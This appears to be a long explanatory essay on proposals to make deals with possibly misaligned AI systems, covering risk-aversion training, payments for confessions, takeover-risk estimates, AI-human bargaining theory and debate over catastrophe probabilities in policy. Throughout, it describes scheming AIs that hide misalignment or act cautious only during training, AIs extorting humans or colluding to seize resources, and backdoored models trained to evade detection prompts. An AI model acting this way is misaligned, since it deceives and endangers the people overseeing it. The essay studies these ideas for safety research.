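Current models are much less risk-averse than the proposal requires. In tests reported in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty (the risk premium) at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. At 15%, a model values an even chance of $10 million the same as a certain $4.25 million, whereas an AI with the utility function above would accept $69 instead of the gamble.

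Developers can train models to be more cautious, but only on low-stakes gambles, since they can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether caution learned on such gambles carries over to ones with astronomically high stakes. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B chose the safe "cooperate" option on 2% of the very high-stakes questions. After training on examples of risk-averse answers, it did so on about 70%.

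This is a large improvement but far from a safeguard. If a model had ten chances to rebel and cooperated independently with 70% probability each time, it would cooperate on all ten only about 3% of the time. Real choices would not be independent, and a model might act differently when it has a real opportunity than when it answers a hypothetical question about money.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote statements describing a character, such as "I am risk-averse", and trained four models to behave as if those statements were always in their instructions. They then tested the models on decisions presented in unfamiliar formats, such as inside a larger task. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose the appropriately risk-averse option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained on example answers. But on the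 two Gemma models, training on examples worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious.

The character training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more strongly. This could interfere with deals in which developers pay only after checking the AI's work. If payment comes after five years, developers would have to offer $633 instead of $393 to an AI that discounts the future by 10% a year, and nearly $3,000 to one that discounts it by 50% a year. That is still cheap, but an AI that cared only about the next few minutes would ignore the offer.

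Another danger is that an AI that already has ambitious goals and knows it is in training could make cautious choices only until training ends. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instill risk aversion before an AI develops such goals. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples, but they acknowledge that nobody knows in what order future systems will develop these traits.

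### Why a good deal might fail

The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that three problems can lead rational states to war even when a settlement would leave both sides better off: private information, issues that can't be divided, and an inability to make binding promises. Stastny and colleagues apply all three to bargaining with AI.

Private information gives each side a reason to mislead the other. In the first example, the AI would accept 4.4% of the future but might claim to need 40%, while humans who would give up as much as 44% might claim that 5% was their limit. The AI also takes a risk by negotiating. If it admits to being misaligned, its developers can end the talks and retrain it, and by default it won't remember the conversation.

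The research plan *Agenda* suggests a "negotiation box" to limit what an AI reveals by bargaining. Each side would appoint an AI delegate, and the two delegates would exchange private information in a secure environment. They would publish only their conclusion, and the organizers would then erase the delegates' memories. A simpler option is for developers to tell every AI to bargain as if it were misaligned. Taking part would then not reveal whether an AI was misaligned, and a misaligned AI would expose itself only by accepting an offer.

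Some disputes are hard to settle because the parties can't or won't share what they disagree over, as with the status of Jerusalem. Stastny and colleagues think this will rarely prevent a deal with an AI, because most goals an AI might have differ from human goals without opposing them. Humans could agree to make some paperclips for an AI that wants them. They should refuse to provide anything they find abhorrent, however useful the AI's help would be.

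The inability to make binding promises is the most serious of the three problems. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sue a company that breaks its word. The company will also have less reason to pay once it has the AI's help. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2004 that private information can also be seen as a commitment problem. If developers could bind themselves not to exploit what an AI told them, the AI would have less reason to hide the truth.

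### Making promises believable

Stastny and colleagues propose a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of misaligned AIs, so that an AI has someone other than its developer to rely on. The developer would donate money for a particular AI, and the trustees would spend it as the AI wished, as long as this was legal and did not endanger humanity. It would be important to choose the trustees carefully, because courts have little experience with such duties.

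Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a scheme suggested by Gabriel Weil. The AI promises to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans promise to compensate it later if they can verify that it complied. Delaying compensation gives developers time to build better tools for checking the AI's conduct. It also gives the AI a reason to want humans to stay in control, since otherwise nobody will compensate it.

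An AI may still doubt that the offer is real, because researchers often place models in invented situations to see how they behave. In *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden of the AI safety organization Redwood Research proposes an "honesty string", a phrase that a company would include only in truthful messages to its models. The company would normally block outside users from sending it. Researchers could still test models in invented situations, as long as they left the phrase out. Finnveden also wants companies to compensate AIs that are harmed as a result of helping, especially if someone deceived them.

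Keeping small promises now would create a track record. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked. In one version, they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice if it objected. It accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the $4,000. But offering money had no more effect on its behavior than offering to take its objections to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models. The experiment shows that an AI may respond to a chance to object, but not that payment adds anything.

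Developers also need a reason to trust the AI. They can check a report of a security flaw immediately, but might need years to judge a piece of safety research, and may never be sure that an AI has stopped considering rebellion. Evidence of misalignment is therefore the easiest thing to get through a deal. The AI can also provide it in a single conversation, whereas long-term work requires other copies of the AI to keep a promise they didn't make. Stastny and colleagues suggest training the AI on documents about the deal so that every copy knows about it, but they are not certain this would work.

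Even if both sides trust each other, the negotiators may not be able to deliver what the AI wants. A company can't give away 4.4% of the future, for example, because it doesn't own it. A government might object to a private company negotiating with a dangerous system, and future voters might refuse to honor the deal. There may also be little time to negotiate if AI progresses quickly from systems too weak to be worth making a deal with to systems so strong that they would refuse one.

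### Objections to paying

Paying AIs could encourage the behavior that developers want to prevent. An article in Transformer describes a hypothetical company that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming. An AI might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it later. Stastny and colleagues suggest paying only AIs that really are schemers, which would make this problem worse because an honest AI would earn nothing.

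Forethought's version reduces the problem by paying every AI a wage, whether or not it is misaligned. This needn't be wasteful, because an aligned AI would probably spend its wages on things its developers value. But developers would still have to pay extra for a confession, since a misaligned AI that revealed itself could lose its job. They could limit the problem by paying more for convincing evidence than for a bare admission, and by making only one offer, restricted to past behavior, though an AI that learned about that offer might still expect another.

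A commenter on Stastny and colleagues' proposal compared it to negotiating with terrorists. Governments refuse to pay ransoms because the prospect of payment encourages people to take hostages. The reply was that humans are worse off when someone takes a hostage, but better off if an AI that is already misaligned offers to help. This is convincing if the AI sells honest work or information, but less so if it demands money for not attacking, because rewarding a threat can invite more threats. The commenter also suggested making failed rebellion as unpleasant as possible for the AI. Another participant called this immoral and an extremely bad idea, and a third pointed out that humans would then be the ones making threats.

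A misaligned AI could use a deal to manipulate people. It might exaggerate the danger it poses to get better terms, or accept payment for research that only looks sound. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the terms in advance, paying only for results they can check, and postponing payment for the rest. They can also vet how the AI spends its money. Thornley and MacAskill compare small payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals, who already command troops. The wine hardly helps them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to try. This comparison holds only for small payments, such as 10 cents a day, and not for a large share of the future.

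Making promises could backfire. A commenter on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* objected that companies "cannot come close to guaranteeing" how anyone will treat old models in the distant future, because they may lack the power to control it. If companies break such promises, later AIs will have good reason to distrust human offers. Companies can avoid this by promising only what they can deliver soon, which is enough for an AI that wants a few hundred dollars. But an AI that values resources linearly wants a share of the far future, and a company could honestly offer it only a chance that later generations will honor the deal.

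The deal might also be a bad one for the AI even if everyone keeps their word. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Transformer that if an AI reveals its misalignment, its developers may modify it or keep it out of use. It would then lose any chance to contribute to, and benefit from, a future in which humans and AIs cooperate. Developers would have to offer enough to make up for that loss, so a confession would require a larger payment if the AI expected to earn more by staying in use.

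## Estimating how much such deals would reduce the risk

In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden roughly estimates the effect of a campaign to make an AI company promise 10% of its equity to AIs. The company would also repay any AI that helped humans to its own detriment, even without a negotiated deal. He concludes that the campaign would lower the probability of AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. He puts that probability at roughly 20%, so the campaign would remove about 0.7% of the risk.

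Finnveden starts with a difficult scenario in which AIs often have goals that their developers did not intend, hide this, and have a 50% chance of taking over. He then multiplies five factors.

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Payment changes an AI's mind about cooperating | 15% | 15% |
| Discount because other AIs might cooperate anyway | 50% | 7.5% |
| Fall in takeover risk if an AI cooperates | 17 points | 1.3 points |
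| The difficult scenario is the real one | 20% | 0.26 points |
| Discount for what people would already know | 55% | 0.14 points |

### Where the five numbers come from

The 15% covers several kinds of AI, but Finnveden analyzes only one in detail, an AI that values resources linearly and expects other AIs to have different goals. He thinks promises would have a 25% chance of winning it over. To estimate how common such AIs would be, he multiplies a 60% chance that a scheming AI cares about resources in the long run, a 50% chance that it cares about how much it gets, and a 75% chance that other AIs don't share its goals. He rounds the result to 20%. He guesses that promises would be half as likely to work on the other 80%, which gives 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 15%. Two-thirds of the 15% therefore comes from AIs for which he made no detailed calculation.

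Those other AIs could respond to payment very differently. Some might want so little that they would probably get it without a deal. For example, an AI content with a millionth of the universe's resources would get them if just one person in a thousand were grateful enough to give it a thousandth of their share, so a formal promise would add little.

An AI with mixed desires could be much easier to influence than one that values resources linearly. Suppose a tiny payment would satisfy half of what the AI wants, while the other half grows in proportion to its resources. If it expects to receive the tiny payment anyway, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 50%. Raising the expected payment to 1% of all resources lifts that threshold to 50.5%, so the raise changes the AI's mind only if its chance is between those two figures. If its chance is equally likely to be anything from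 0 to 100%, there is a 0.5% probability that it falls in that range, where a rebellion would succeed 50.25% of the time on average. Takeover risk therefore falls by 0.5% × 50.25%, or about 0.25 percentage points. With a purely linear AI, the same payment works only if the AI's chance is below 1%, and the risk falls by 1% × 0.5%, or 0.005 points. Finnveden thinks the assumption of an even spread exaggerates this fifty-fold difference, because an AI's chance of success will probably be close to 0 or 100%.

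The second factor accounts for there being more than one AI. Once one AI has agreed to help, others add much less, so it matters most whether at least one cooperates. Suppose there are three AIs, and the promise raises each one's chance of cooperating from 20% to 35%. The chance that at least one cooperates then rises from 49% to 73%. With ten AIs and a rise from 50% to 65%, the promise makes almost no difference, because the chance that at least one cooperates is already 99.9% without it.

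Finnveden chooses to halve the 15%. If the rest of his calculation stays the same, his first example gives a final answer of 0.44 points and his second gives 0.002, so the choice of discount can change the result about 250-fold. Both examples also treat the AIs as independent. If developers train them in similar ways, they might all accept or all refuse, and then no discount is needed.

An AI that cooperates could help by confessing. Finnveden thinks a confession would cut takeover risk by 20 percentage points if people took it seriously, but he gives only a one-in-three chance that they would, because many would dismiss it as another strange answer to a strange prompt. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* also doubted that an AI could convince skeptics. The AI might be more convincing if it supplied innocent-looking prompts that reliably make its other copies misbehave. It could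 also do useful work, such as monitoring other AIs. Finnveden estimates that this would cut the risk by 10 points, allowing for the possibility that protecting one company isn't enough because its competitors have dangerous systems too. Adding a third of 20 to 10 gives an expected reduction of about 17 points if the AI cooperates.

He gives the difficult scenario a 20% chance of being real. In that scenario, people might still discover the misalignment without a deal, for instance by examining a model's internal workings or stopping an attempted takeover. He puts the chance that they wouldn't at 40%, in which case the promise would keep its full value. If they did discover it, the promise would keep a quarter of its value, since people would already know the most useful thing an AI could tell them and would be more careful. On average, the promise would keep 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 55%, of its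 value.

### How far off the estimate could be

Halving all five numbers reduces the result to about 0.004 points. Doubling them, with a maximum of 100% for each, raises it to about 4. The higher result is almost a thousand times the lower one, but either would require all five numbers to be wrong in the same direction. If each number could independently be too high or too low by a factor of two, the typical error in the product would be a factor of 2 to the power of √5, or about 4.7. The result would then usually lie between about 0.03 and 0.7 points. In practice the errors are probably linked. For example, someone who thinks hidden misalignment is rare may also think that researchers would easily spot it.

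Finnveden assumes that the campaign succeeds and that the company is in the lead when AI starts to advance very quickly. If each of these had a 50% chance, the benefit would fall to 0.035 points. But he counts only what an early campaign would add to what companies would do anyway, so the total value of making deals could be larger.

Only the 20% is purely a belief about misalignment. A skeptic who puts it at 1% and accepts everything else would estimate a risk reduction of 0.007 points. The 17 points depend mainly on what people do, such as whether managers would believe a confession and delay a product because of it. The other three numbers depend on both AIs and people. An AI's response to an offer depends on its goals and on whether humans have kept their word before. The discount for other AIs depends on how much their goals vary and on what other companies offer them. The chance of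 discovering misalignment without a deal depends on how well AIs hide it and how hard people look for it.

Researchers could learn more about the 15% by offering models real deals and honoring them, which everyone interviewed by Transformer recommended. Finnveden suggests checking whether a model gives the same answer when the offer is worded in very different ways, and whether its training has punished confessions. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. Prompts designed to expose the problem also drew out the bad behavior at first, but further training taught the models to stop responding to those prompts while still misbehaving at the trigger. A model that doesn't confess may therefore have learned only that confessing is penalized. Refusals from current models are also weak evidence about future schemers, because current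 models may not be scheming and so may have nothing to confess.

The 55% is easier to study. One team could give models hidden goals, and another could try to find those goals. To study the 17 points, a company could write down what it would do if an AI confessed, and then test its managers with a realistic drill. Neither exercise would show how often ordinary training produces schemers, so the 20% would remain the hardest number to check.

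Finnveden calls the calculation an exercise and a starting point, and advises readers not to take the numbers at face value. He suspects that the 7.5% in the second row may be too low, because payment usually makes a big difference to how people with different values behave. But he says he didn't properly account for AIs that would cooperate in the hope of payment even without the campaign. He still thinks 0.14 points is enough to justify more work on the idea.

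### What to subtract

The estimate leaves out costs. If the company were worth $1 trillion, 10% of its equity would be worth $100 billion. At Shulman and Thornley's value of $10 million per life, cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.14 percentage points is worth about $4.8 trillion to Americans alone. The lowest result, a cut of 0.0044 points, is worth about $150 billion, or $75 billion if only half of takeovers would kill everyone. In that last case, the promise would cost more than it was worth. But the company would not have to pay it all in advance. Finnveden suggests, for example, letting an AI direct $1 billion of harmless spending if it provides convincing evidence of its own misalignment, so the company would pay almost nothing unless it received that evidence.

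More seriously, the promises could increase the risk of takeover. To trust an offer, an AI has to know a lot about its situation, and the same knowledge could help it plan a rebellion. If this raised the chance of takeover in the difficult scenario by one percentage point, the overall risk would rise by 0.2 points, which is more than the whole benefit.

Kokotajlo (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, wanted companies to treat some advanced AIs more like employees than property, in case they were misaligned or could be wronged. Because nobody knew how likely either was, he designed the proposal, including its promises to the AIs, so that it would not get in the way of a company's other goals.

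### Settlement as an argument for speed

The prospect of deals can also support an argument for building AI faster. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI, favors faster development. He thinks a misaligned AI would probably rather reach a settlement with humans than fight them. He estimates about a 5% chance that misaligned AI will directly cause human extinction if transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, arrives this century. He also argues that delay would lead to the deaths of people whom AI-driven medicine could have saved.

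Barnett's 5% matches the median in Grace's 2023 survey, a figure people often quote as a reason for caution. But the survey figure also covers permanent disempowerment, which Barnett's excludes. Barnett also sees less at stake than many people who worry about extinction. He thinks human extinction would be a tragedy, but not the end of everything valuable, because a civilization of AIs could continue.

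In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Theft or violence could get it shut down, which would end its paperclip production. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it could buy paperclips openly, and would do better by trading than fighting. Barnett bases this on Fearon's theory that wars come from failed bargaining.

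Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory in more detail. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war and *d* the share of all resources that the war would destroy. The AI expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humans expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for the two sides to divide. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of resources, each side expects 40% from fighting. Both would prefer any settlement that gives each of them more than 40%.

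But the two sides may disagree about *p*. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, from fighting, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AIs. They have never fought a war that either could learn from, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory.

Agreeing about *p* might not help humans much. If an AI is certain to win, it expects 1 − *d* from war, where *d* is the share of resources the war would destroy, so it has no reason to leave humans more than *d*. If the war would destroy 1% of resources, humans can get at most 1%. A stronger AI could probably win with less destruction, which would lower that limit.

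Barnett has suggested that people could live well on a tiny share of total resources, because AI would make that total enormous. But people would need their share before most of that growth happened. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometer, everyone alive today would occupy about 4% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third of it. An AI in a hurry to expand might want land and energy most at the beginning. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes how the AI's industry could kill people as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans, if protecting people required more resources than the AI was willing to give up.

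Trade doesn't guarantee people enough to live on either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, but this doesn't ensure that the weaker party will earn a living. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares Earth's share of the Sun's energy to $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. That sum is trivial to a billionaire, but he still wouldn't pay it for a cookie he could buy for less elsewhere.

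This also limits a proposal by Peter Salib and Goldstein, which *Beyond Control* summarizes. In their model, a bare promise to leave AIs alone produces only a fragile peace, because humans could still gain by attacking first. Property and contract rights make peace more stable by giving both sides continuing gains from trade. But those gains last only while humans have something to sell that AIs can't get more cheaply.

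Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in reply to Barnett. If an AI would profit from secretly releasing a deadly virus, humans could make a deal by paying it not to, but this is extortion and invites larger demands. Several AIs might also agree among themselves to divide up what humans own.

Barnett's argument is strongest for AIs of roughly human ability, which have a lot to lose by fighting. The replies mostly concern later systems that could win. Even a peaceful settlement with such a system could leave people permanently poor and powerless. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count toward Barnett's 5%.

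### Agreements that must come early

If a weaker party's position is likely to get worse, it should try to settle before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues more generally that some agreements are possible only while both sides are unsure. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from agreeing on a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterward.

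Forethought's main example is a race between the United States and China in which the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries are risk-averse, in that they value each tenfold increase in resources equally. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each values the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each 5,000. The table shows what happens as the odds become less even.

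| Stronger side's chance | It would accept | Weaker side would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 9% |

Waiting reduces the amount left to divide on average, though the amount can rise if the weaker side catches up. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning, so 84% is left to divide. It expects that within a year its chance of winning will either rise to 95% (with probability two-thirds) or fall to 50% (with probability one-third). The average amount left after a year is 2/3 × 37% + 1/3 × 98%, or about 57%. The leader might still hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it enough to make an early deal worthwhile for both.

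This result holds only if both sides are risk-averse, agree on the odds, and expect the winner to take almost everything. The smallest share a risk-neutral AI would accept rises in proportion to its chance of winning, so delaying a deal until that chance had risen from 50% to 95% would cut the most humans could keep from about half to 5%.

The agreement must also bind the eventual winner, who will have a strong incentive to break it. Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in step and inspect each other, so that neither gets far enough ahead to ignore the other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting their defenses against nuclear weapons. Alternatively, the countries could jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some such arrangement could work, but thinks leaders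 may consider it too strange or untested.

Individuals could make early agreements too. Suppose Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units of resources if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, with equal odds. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob is risk-averse. Bob could promise Annie 30 units in a boom in return for 8 if there isn't one. Annie's expected resources would rise from 55 to 66, and the least Bob could end up with would rise from 10 to 18. People could also bet on moral questions. Someone who would do far more good with money if a certain moral theory is true could arrange to be richer in that case, with a trusted AI as the judge. But courts generally won't enforce promises of income from contracts that don't yet exist, which could rule out the largest of these deals.

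The case for waiting is that people would otherwise make enormous and possibly irreversible decisions before they understood them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Someone who sold her claim to future resources today might later realize how much good she could have done with it. If AI had replaced human labor by then, she couldn't earn it back. People who bargain early might also act on moral mistakes they would later have recognized.

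Forethought proposes protections including tests of whether people understand what they are signing, rules for canceling deals that were foolish from the start, expiry dates, and a cap on how much anyone can commit, such as 10% of their future resources. It favors allowing a few of the most promising deals first. It is most enthusiastic about agreements between great powers, but expects them to be the hardest to achieve.

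A limited agreement could provide much of the benefit. Suppose the two countries promise only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the resources. If they are equally likely to win, each has an even chance of getting 9,000 units or 1,000. With the same attitude to risk, each would value this as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an equal split. The winner could decide later what to do with the other 90%.

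## Arguments for and against stating a figure in public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because people who don't believe the figures would also bear the consequences. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity can change her career or her savings plan without convincing anyone else, but a government that bans a product because of the same figure imposes the ban on everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics forecasting AI catastrophe, and they accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

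Some opponents of stating a figure argue that a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, a trusted model or her own judgment. For AI catastrophe, they say, there are no comparable past cases and no trusted model, so only judgment is left. They think judgment can't justify costly public measures to the people who would bear the cost.

### Past cases

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records they use, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Tetlock has pointed out that a forecaster in 2015 could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

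Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI catastrophe differs from such events only in degree, but consider the difference very large. Researchers have compared AI catastrophe with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

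The law professor Matthew Tokson replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that each part of the scenario has partial precedents, even though the whole does not. When he wrote, AI already outperformed people at chess, Go and many standardized tests. Some systems had already defeated their developers' purpose, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all. Other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

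These precedents make the danger credible, but they are consistent with a wide range of figures. Suppose that one species in a million normally dies out each year. At 100 to 1,000 times that rate, a species that shares the planet with humans has a 1 to 10% chance of dying out within a century. Large mammals did much worse when humans first reached their continents, while rats have thrived. A forecaster has to decide which of these animals humanity would most resemble, and cannot determine that from the extinction records.

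### Models

A model can produce a probability even for something that has never happened. A poker player who can see six cards, four of them hearts, knows that nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts. She can calculate her chance of drawing a heart next as 9/46, or about 20%, without data from past games.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises and extend the pattern to sizes that nobody has seen. With data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics, they can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and end farming worldwide. They can then combine the two results to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophic impact.

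The future of AI depends on inventions and political choices, which follow no comparable pattern. Some researchers have estimated the computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far less reliable than the asteroid model. It also only helps estimate when such AI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

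A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology noted another difference between asteroids and AI. Researchers can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody tried to deflect them, which gives a clear baseline for judging the value of trying. AI has no such baseline, which is why Christiano was uneasy about his figure for a world where nobody tries to avoid a takeover.

Even a good model may be wrong, and no model can supply the probability of its own failure. Suppose a model puts some risk at one in a million, but its builders think there is a 1% chance that they made a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of that figure comes from their guess about mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who allows for such errors is guessing. But this is also true of estimates of asteroid risk, so a guess can't be enough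 to disqualify an estimate, and it matters how much of the estimate depends on the guess.

### Judgment alone

For AI catastrophe, nearly all of the estimate depends on judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants speculated that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might leave Earth alone because space has more resources. Narayanan and Kapoor find no reason here to trust the forecasters' hunches more than anyone else's. Nobody has a strong track record of predicting events like this, which might have made up for the weak explanations.

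In their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they call the whole idea of estimating the probability "not meaningful". In their essay, they make the weaker claim that current estimates are unreliable, and they accept that this could change.

An estimate is unreliable if it could easily be far from the truth, and uninformative if people would have given the same answer whatever the truth was. A bathroom scale that is often wrong by ten kilograms is unreliable, but it can still distinguish an adult from a toddler. The huge spread of estimates alone proves that most of them are unreliable.

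Narayanan and Kapoor go further and write that the figures mainly reflect how much people fret about AI. The tournament gives some reason to doubt this. Its AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI but about 0.004% for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, so they weren't treating every frightening event alike. The comparison doesn't show whether they weighed the arguments about AI correctly.

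### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among colleagues who share that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will give some chance that it goes badly. In the AI safety community, stating a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also have ties to effective altruism, and worry about extinction may draw people to forecasting. If a group of forecasters always favored the incumbent, people would notice after a few elections, but forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes that could reveal a similar bias.

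These are good reasons to discount the 25% median from the meeting of AI safety leaders, but they apply less to lower figures. In Grace's 2023 survey, the median estimate among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject was 5%, the same as for everyone else, and only 9% of the tournament's superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup.

There are also reasons to expect underestimates. AI researchers earn their living from the technology and may not want to believe that it could kill people. Superforecasters gave low probabilities to the progress that AI made between 2022 and 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find the case for underestimates less persuasive, and they leave it out because they think the people who call for restrictions have the burden of proof. But the burden of proof has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is, and correcting only for overestimates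 would bias the figure downward.

Doubt about a figure doesn't justify assuming a lower one, nor does it justify assuming 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high and that nobody can know. By the same reasoning, the estimates may be far too low. One reader asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the danger.

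### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Companies and researchers who would lose access could ask why the government believes the risk is 1% and not 0.01%, and no official could give an answer that a reasonable skeptic would have to accept. This argument is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on the estimates being too high.

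Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to calculate the dangers exactly, although he accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He also cites a claim that most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 survey, a majority did so for only one of three wordings of the question, and that majority was 51%. The median rose to 10% in the 2024 survey, but experts are too evenly split for their estimates to establish what a reasonable person must believe.

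For uncertain risks of catastrophe, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. This rule doesn't require precise probabilities, but it isn't much help if extinction is possible both with and without regulation, because the worst cases are then equally bad. Policymakers still have to judge which policy makes extinction less likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would make it more likely.

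The legitimacy principle is also hard to apply when inaction puts people in danger. A person who thinks AI might kill her family can reasonably reject a developer's belief that it won't. Häggström reasons similarly when he demands worldwide consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it worse for a state to restrict people wrongly than to let a company endanger them. Many liberals would agree, but this is a view about the role of government, and doubts about forecasting can't establish it.

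The exemption for private decisions raises the same problem. A developer could rely on its own guess that the risk was acceptable when deciding whether to train a more powerful AI, even though the decision might affect everyone. A government that guessed the risk was too high could not act on that guess. The exemption also implies that the forecasts contain some information, since otherwise they wouldn't help companies either.

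*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the same two authors that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, argues that the other inputs to a cost-benefit calculation are just as doubtful as the probability. Nobody knows how much good a restriction would prevent, or even whether it would make AI safer. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be, and there is no obvious way to quantify the harm of a government exceeding its authority. In their experience, many scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill did so because the justifications didn't convince them that the state had the right to intervene.

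In May 2026 they made a similar case, with little mention of probabilities, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* It ranks government measures by how extraordinary they are. A measure is more extraordinary if it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who wouldn't cause those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the more justification it needs. One example is the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because officials feared it would help criminals hide their communications. Court rulings and later decisions by the executive branch undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

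The scale improves on a flat rule against acting on controversial beliefs because it lets weak evidence support mild measures, such as testing models before release. But the essay is mostly about people misusing AI, and the encryption example fits misuse better than an AI takeover. The government could have tightened the encryption rules again if criminals had benefited more than expected, but it couldn't do so after humanity had permanently lost control. To decide whether a measure is sufficiently justified, officials also still need some idea of how likely the harm is.

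### Guesses that nobody states

Grace, of AI Impacts, argues that governments can't avoid guessing how much good and harm a technology will do, because any decision to rush or regulate it depends on such a guess. When there is no trustworthy model, she would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guess of whoever makes the decision.

An official's decision often implies a probability, even if she has never thought of a number. Suppose a measure would cost Americans $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion, so the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above about 0.03%. An official who accepts those inputs but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk is lower than that. She might instead doubt that the measure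 would work, or that the government has the right to impose it, but then her objection isn't about the size of the risk.

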